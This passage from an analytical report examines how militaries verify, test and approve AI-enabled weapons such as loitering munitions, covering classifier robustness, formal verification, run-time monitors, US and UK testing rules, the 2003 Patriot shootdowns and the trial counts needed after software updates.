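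These percentages do not carry over directly to the munition, because picking the right model out of 40 is harder than separating military from civilian vehicles, and confusing two kinds of van would not make an attack unlawful. But Shaya's network is not the only one that fails this way. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the civilian images, also found that methods with good results on earlier datasets failed on new scenes and angles.

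Liezenga and colleagues set an easier task with ordinary cameras. Detectors trained on civilian images had to find people and vehicles in footage from military sites in France and Norway, but did not have to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. Average precision combines how many of the objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right, and the best detector scored nearly 30%. Further training on drone footage of Chinese cities improved results on aerial footage but worsened them on footage shot from the ground. The researchers concluded that training on military data is still crucial.

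Even a comparison between products can mislead a ministry choosing which to buy if the products are tested under only one set of conditions. *SULAND v2* (2026) tested landmine detectors under familiar and unfamiliar conditions and found that their ranking changed between the two. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

### What a proof can cover

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a defined set, instead of testing a sample of them. For an image classifier, the usual property is that the label stays the same for every input within a set distance of a given image. For example, each colour value may change by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. Even a tiny photograph has too many variations to test individually, so the software calculates bounds on what each layer of the network can produce. If these bounds guarantee that the correct label's score stays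 above all the others, the property holds. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the software splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving that a network had the specified property or by finding a counterexample. Three tools settled all 186 problems on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks, each with just five inputs, for avoiding collisions between aircraft.

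Image classifiers are harder to verify. In one set of 60 problems, chosen to include some that the winning tool had previously failed to settle in 1,000 seconds, the tool settled 38. The classifiers had been specially trained to be robust, and they worked on very small images. One labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly, but the tool could prove only 66.0% to be both correct and stable under changes of up to 2 in each colour value. For another, with changes of up to 8, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

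The distances are also tiny in physical terms. In a benchmark on indoor robots, the best tools settled 99 of 100 problems about a moving camera. But the movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, much less than a drone moves between two frames.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, so a ministry would also need to check the tool it used. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can verify. The computational limits may ease quickly, though. Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months, mostly with Anthropic's Claude, and it gave no wrong answers.

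Faster computers will not provide the missing specification, because nobody can define "civilian" in terms of pixels. In collision avoidance, engineers can write the property in terms of the inputs, for example that the system must not advise a turn towards an aircraft that is within a given distance and approaching at a given speed. Additional Protocol I defines civilians roughly as people who do not belong to the armed forces or similar groups, and withdraws their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Yet a farmer guarding livestock can wear the same clothes and carry the same rifle as a fighter, and a civilian lorry can become a lawful target because of the cargo under its tarpaulin.

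The proofs avoid this difficulty by starting from an image that a person has already labeled and showing that the classifier gives near-copies the same label. If the classifier labels an ambulance as a military target, the software can also prove that near-copies of that image get the same wrong label.

### Monitors with a safe fallback

Another approach is to assume that the learned component will sometimes be wrong and to limit the damage. A run-time monitor is a separate, simpler program that checks the system during use and triggers a safe fallback action when the system is about to break a limit. Engineers can write the monitor by hand and verify it as DO-178C requires, even if they cannot verify the learned component. Bezzecchi and colleagues list monitors and formal methods among the kinds of evidence that EASA is exploring.

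This approach works very well for the munition's map boundary. The monitor compares a measured position with a stored line, and the fallback is to call off the attack and turn back. Collision avoidance works in much the same way, using distance and closing speed. Monitors could also enforce the limits on area and duration that the ICRC wants in a treaty. But monitors are only as reliable as their sensors. An opponent who fakes the satellite navigation signal can make the munition appear to be inside the boundary, so the designer needs a second source of position data.

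A monitor is much less suited to checking a target's status, because it would need its own way of telling whether a vehicle is civilian. Developers train classifiers for this task because a short hand-written program can't do it. A monitor can catch some mistakes by looking for indirect warning signs, such as a low confidence score, an image unlike the training data, or a disagreement between camera and radar. But Simpson's program was mostly wrong despite 90% confidence, and a monitor that relied on that score could have let many of those errors through.

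Designers can sometimes use location as a proxy for protected status, for example by blocking all attacks near the hospitals on a map. That protects the buildings but not an ambulance on the road. The right fallback also depends on the weapon. A loitering munition that holds its fire usually harms no civilians, but an interceptor that holds its fire may let a missile hit a town. The interceptor's designer has to decide in advance whether firing wrongly or failing to fire would be worse.

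## Testing the whole weapon and keeping its approval valid

A defence ministry can test a loitering munition's classifier and verify its boundary monitor and still not know whether the whole weapon works. The classifier may run too slowly on the small processor in the airframe, the radio may drop out behind a hill, or the operators may misread the screen. Militaries look for such problems through test and evaluation, both before a system enters service and afterwards. The United States and Britain have published rules for doing this with systems that use AI.

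### The rules and their status

The main American text is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and, as of March 2026, had last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in late July. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a public announcement of a new text, so the 2023 version is still the one to use.

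The directive covers policy and approval. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a binding manual, sets out the procedures for operational testing, in which military users try the system under realistic conditions. Developmental testing comes earlier, while engineers are still building the system. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives non-binding advice on it.

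The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. In a public dispute in February 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier models were not yet reliable enough. Operational testers would normally check such a claim about performance, but because the manual excludes generative AI, it contains no procedure for doing so.

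Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice. Its cover note weakens the compulsory requirements by calling the document "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. The ministry promised a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026, but the 2024 version still seems to be current. According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, each major organisation in the ministry has now appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance.

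NATO's 2021 principle on reliability closely follows the Pentagon's. Both call for well-defined uses and for testing within those uses, but neither includes a minimum numerical standard for a weapon to meet.

### From prototype to trials

The munition's developers first have to specify the conditions of use. Before formal development, the Department of Defense directive requires senior officials to check that the design keeps attacks within a period and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If the weapon can't do that, it must break off the attack or ask the operator. Engineers can test this once someone sets numerical limits on time and area. But developers may describe the conditions that suit their sensor instead of the ones the army will face. If they write "open desert, daylight" and the next war is in towns, all their test results may be accurate but useless for that war.

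Simulation comes next, and it can include situations too rare or dangerous to stage, such as a navigation failure over a crowd. Each American service has a test agency separate from the developers, and the manual requires its testers to establish that a simulator represents the weapon and its surroundings faithfully before they rely on it. Even if they repeat 59 real flights in the simulator and it predicts every outcome correctly, the formula for failure-free trials lets them claim with 95% confidence only that the simulator is wrong in fewer than 5% of cases. A million simulated attacks without a failure would then still not support a claim of a 0.1% failure rate in real attacks.

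On a range, testers fly the real munition against real vehicles and collect its images, decisions and flight data. The Department of Defense manual is strongest on this kind of testing. It requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. This set must share no examples with the training data and must include some unfamiliar conditions. Testers must also consider the effects of compressing a model to fit on different hardware, because the compressed classifier may make mistakes that the laboratory version did not.

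Test ranges are less cluttered than battlefields. Safety officers keep civilians out, so a classifier that confuses tanks with buses may pass because the test includes no buses. Flying repeatedly over the same dozen vehicles adds little evidence, since the sightings are not independent.

Trials of complete systems find faults that component tests miss. During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled and another hit it and ran over its deck. Reuters attributed this and an earlier accident to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. A munition that combines one company's airframe with another's classifier could have the same kind of problem, although the boats were not choosing targets.

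In the last trials before approval, ordinary operators use the weapon against an opponent. American testers must measure how well users predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected. They must also include attempts to deceive the AI or corrupt its data. The service's test agency judges the results, and for major programmes the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees its work. These trials can still make the weapon look better than it is. The soldiers playing the enemy have perhaps a few weeks to find its weaknesses, while a real enemy has months and can study the wreckage. The operators know that testers have probably planned some errors, so they watch more carefully than they would after many quiet nights on deployment.

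### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that can fire automatically or wait for an operator's approval. In March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. In early April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found several causes. Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for that label covered many missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado's descent towards its base matched them. The aircraft's encrypted identification signal had probably failed, and the battery had not loaded the codes for the backup signal. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from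 the United States, so the operators lacked headquarters' wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and included little about false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

A person approved the shot, but almost everything that person knew came from the software, which used settings other people had chosen. It would therefore be wrong to call this either a software error or a human error.

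Such combinations are hard to find by testing. If four independent faults each occur in one encounter in ten, all four coincide in one encounter in 10,000, which a few dozen trials would almost certainly miss. A US Defense Science Board task force later counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during the main phase of the war. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a rare combination was likely to occur. Testers therefore have to construct bad combinations deliberately, for example by removing the radio link and the identification signal in the same trial.

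### Who approves the weapon, and against what mark

The Department of Defense directive requires two senior reviews of most autonomous weapons, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. At the second review, after the trials, the officials decide whether the results are good enough. They must confirm, among other things, that the tests assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and that a legal review is complete.

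Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews, and so are weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles while an operator supervises. Patriot would probably qualify, so a system like the one that shot down the Tornado could enter service without the most senior level of review, though it would still need testing.

The directive's definition of failure is much more useful than a machinery standard's because it includes human error, decoys and unanticipated situations. An attack on an ambulance is therefore a failure even if every component worked. But the weapon only has to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving its mission, and the directive does not define "acceptable". It assigns the under secretary for research to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but nearly four years later, none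 appear to be public.

| Rule | Force in December 2026 | Pass mark | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding; 2023 text, with an update ordered | "Sufficient confidence", with no figure | The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in urgent military need |
| Manual on operational testing | Binding; 2024 text | Each programme sets its own | The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can approve exceptions for systems on that office's oversight list |
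| Guidebook on developmental testing | Advice; 2025 text | None | Nobody has to, because it is optional |
| JSP 936 | Compulsory where it says "must"; 2024 text | No general figure | Teams that cannot yet comply plan a route to compliance |

These rules are mostly about process. They ensure that somebody tests the weapon and signs for the result, which is very useful. Each programme can reasonably set its own figures, since a missile interceptor at sea and a munition over a town need different ones. But a programme that sets an easy standard and meets it has complied just as fully as one that meets a hard standard. The British text states explicitly that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does, so the ministry does not list acceptable and unacceptable systems.

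The urgent waiver covers the senior reviews but not the testing required by a separate section of the directive. Skipping both would also require relief from the testing rules.

### Monitoring and updates

Approval is based on evidence about one version of the weapon in one set of conditions, and both will change. The Department of Defense manual requires a monitoring plan, timely detection of changes in the incoming data, and support for automatic alerts and for reverting to an earlier version if problems appear.

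Monitoring is unusually difficult for a loitering munition, which destroys itself along with any evidence it has not transmitted. The transmitted data can also be misleading. If the classifier mistakes an ambulance for a military vehicle, the log records an attack on a military vehicle. Unless somebody checks the site or studies the images, the mistake counts as a success, so a low error rate in the logs may only reflect a lack of checking.

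The Department of Defense directive calls for "appropriate" testing after a weapon is updated, to make sure that critical safety features still work. New operating states need additional tests, and changes in how the weapon moves between states may require new operational tests of the whole system. Tying tests to operating states suits hand-written software better than a classifier, because a munition with a retrained classifier can keep the same states (searching, tracking, attacking and returning) and still attack different vehicles. The general duty to test still applies, but somebody has to decide which tests are appropriate. The weapon needs new senior reviews only if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval.

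The same directive requires proof, before the weapon is fielded, that engineers can quickly reprogram it to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement is sensible when opponents adapt, but it encourages frequent updates, and each update weakens the evidence from earlier tests. If every version needs 2,995 failure-free trials to support a claimed failure rate below 0.1%, monthly updates would require 35,940 trials a year. If each trial takes ten minutes, one range working day and night would need about 250 days to complete them.

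Even an excellent classifier would be unlikely to keep its approval through repeated tests. With a true failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the claimed limit, it has about a 74% chance of passing once but only a 3% chance of passing twelve times in a row. Bad versions could also pass. If a developer submitted twelve versions with failure rates exactly at the 0.1% limit, there would be a 46% chance that at least one passed.

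If an update changes only the classifier, the ministry doesn't have to repeat every test. Most of the evidence about the warhead, the airframe and the map boundary remains valid, provided that the new classifier doesn't slow down the processor they share. Testers can also run the new version on stored images, which costs almost nothing, but the results become weaker evidence as the images are reused. Developers who hear after each attempt whether they passed will gradually fit the classifier to the independent set without ever seeing it, which is a good reason for the manual's requirement that the set grow over time.

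The old classifier's results are harder to reuse. The manual warns that training can produce different models from the same data, so even a small retraining breaks the link. One way to restore part of it is to compare the two versions directly. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree:

P(new version wrong) ≤ P(old version wrong) + P(the two disagree)

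Suppose 5,990 failure-free trials have shown that the old version's failure rate is below 0.05%. If the new version then gives the same answers as the old one on another 5,990 images from the approved conditions, its failure rate is below 0.1%, with combined confidence of at least 90%. The images don't need labels, so they can come from routine flights. This method works well for an update that should keep the answers the same, such as a faster version of the same network. It doesn't work for an update that teaches the classifier to recognize a new decoy, because that update is meant to change the answers. People would then have to examine the disagreements and run new trials with the decoy.

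None of this works if a supplier can change the software without notice. The White House memorandum requires the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without federal knowledge and approval.

### Who is left to do the testing

The Pentagon's capacity to apply its rules has shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff by about half, to 46, saying many of its functions were redundant. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's next budget request cut the office's proposed funding by two-thirds. The services' own agencies still run the trials, but the cuts weaken independent oversight, the main protection against programmes setting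 themselves low standards.

Congress may push the other way. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the directive's review process into law and specify criteria for testing. It would make the same shrunken office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive opponents. The draft also provides for a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be more valuable than another round of trials, because testers could use it to decide which combinations of faults to construct. But the bill was only a committee draft, and the office would not achieve much without enough staff to do the work.

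The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the methods and tools needed for this testing as "still emerging". The White House memorandum gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods for AI in national security. It also called for plans for an AI test range if Congress provides the money.

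### Secrecy and speed

Militaries have good reasons to keep test results secret. An opponent who learned that a classifier fails in fog, or against a particular kind of netting, would know how to defeat it. Even a detailed public list of test conditions would show which ones the testers had left out.

This is a much weaker objection to common methods. The number of trials that a claim needs is not secret, and an opponent gains little from knowing that testers keep some data hidden from developers. The American manual is public, even though it applies to special-access programmes, which are among the Pentagon's most secret. The White House memorandum also calls for standard methods "at appropriate classification levels" and for publication where appropriate. Allies could agree on the same methods and let cleared inspectors see one another's results. The public, which now has to trust the developer,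 would have to trust the inspectors instead.

The demand for speed has more force, and the Pentagon currently supports it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that schedules a new four-star command for drones and robots to begin operating in October 2027. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction".

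Delay can kill people if drones attack a base while testers finish their paperwork, and an interceptor that works nine times in ten is much better than none. But someone should also record the risk of acting too soon. The Tornado's crew died because a battery went into operation before its communications equipment had arrived.

Testers can save some time without weakening the tests by running automated tests on stored data overnight and preparing scenarios before a new version arrives. A ministry can also approve a weapon quickly for a narrow use and widen the approval later. A run of 299 failure-free trials supports a claimed failure rate below 1%, which may be enough for an interceptor over an empty stretch of sea but not for one beside a civilian airport. An urgent waiver could likewise limit where the weapon is used and set an expiry date by which the missing evidence has to arrive, though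 Directive 3000.09 doesn't require either condition.
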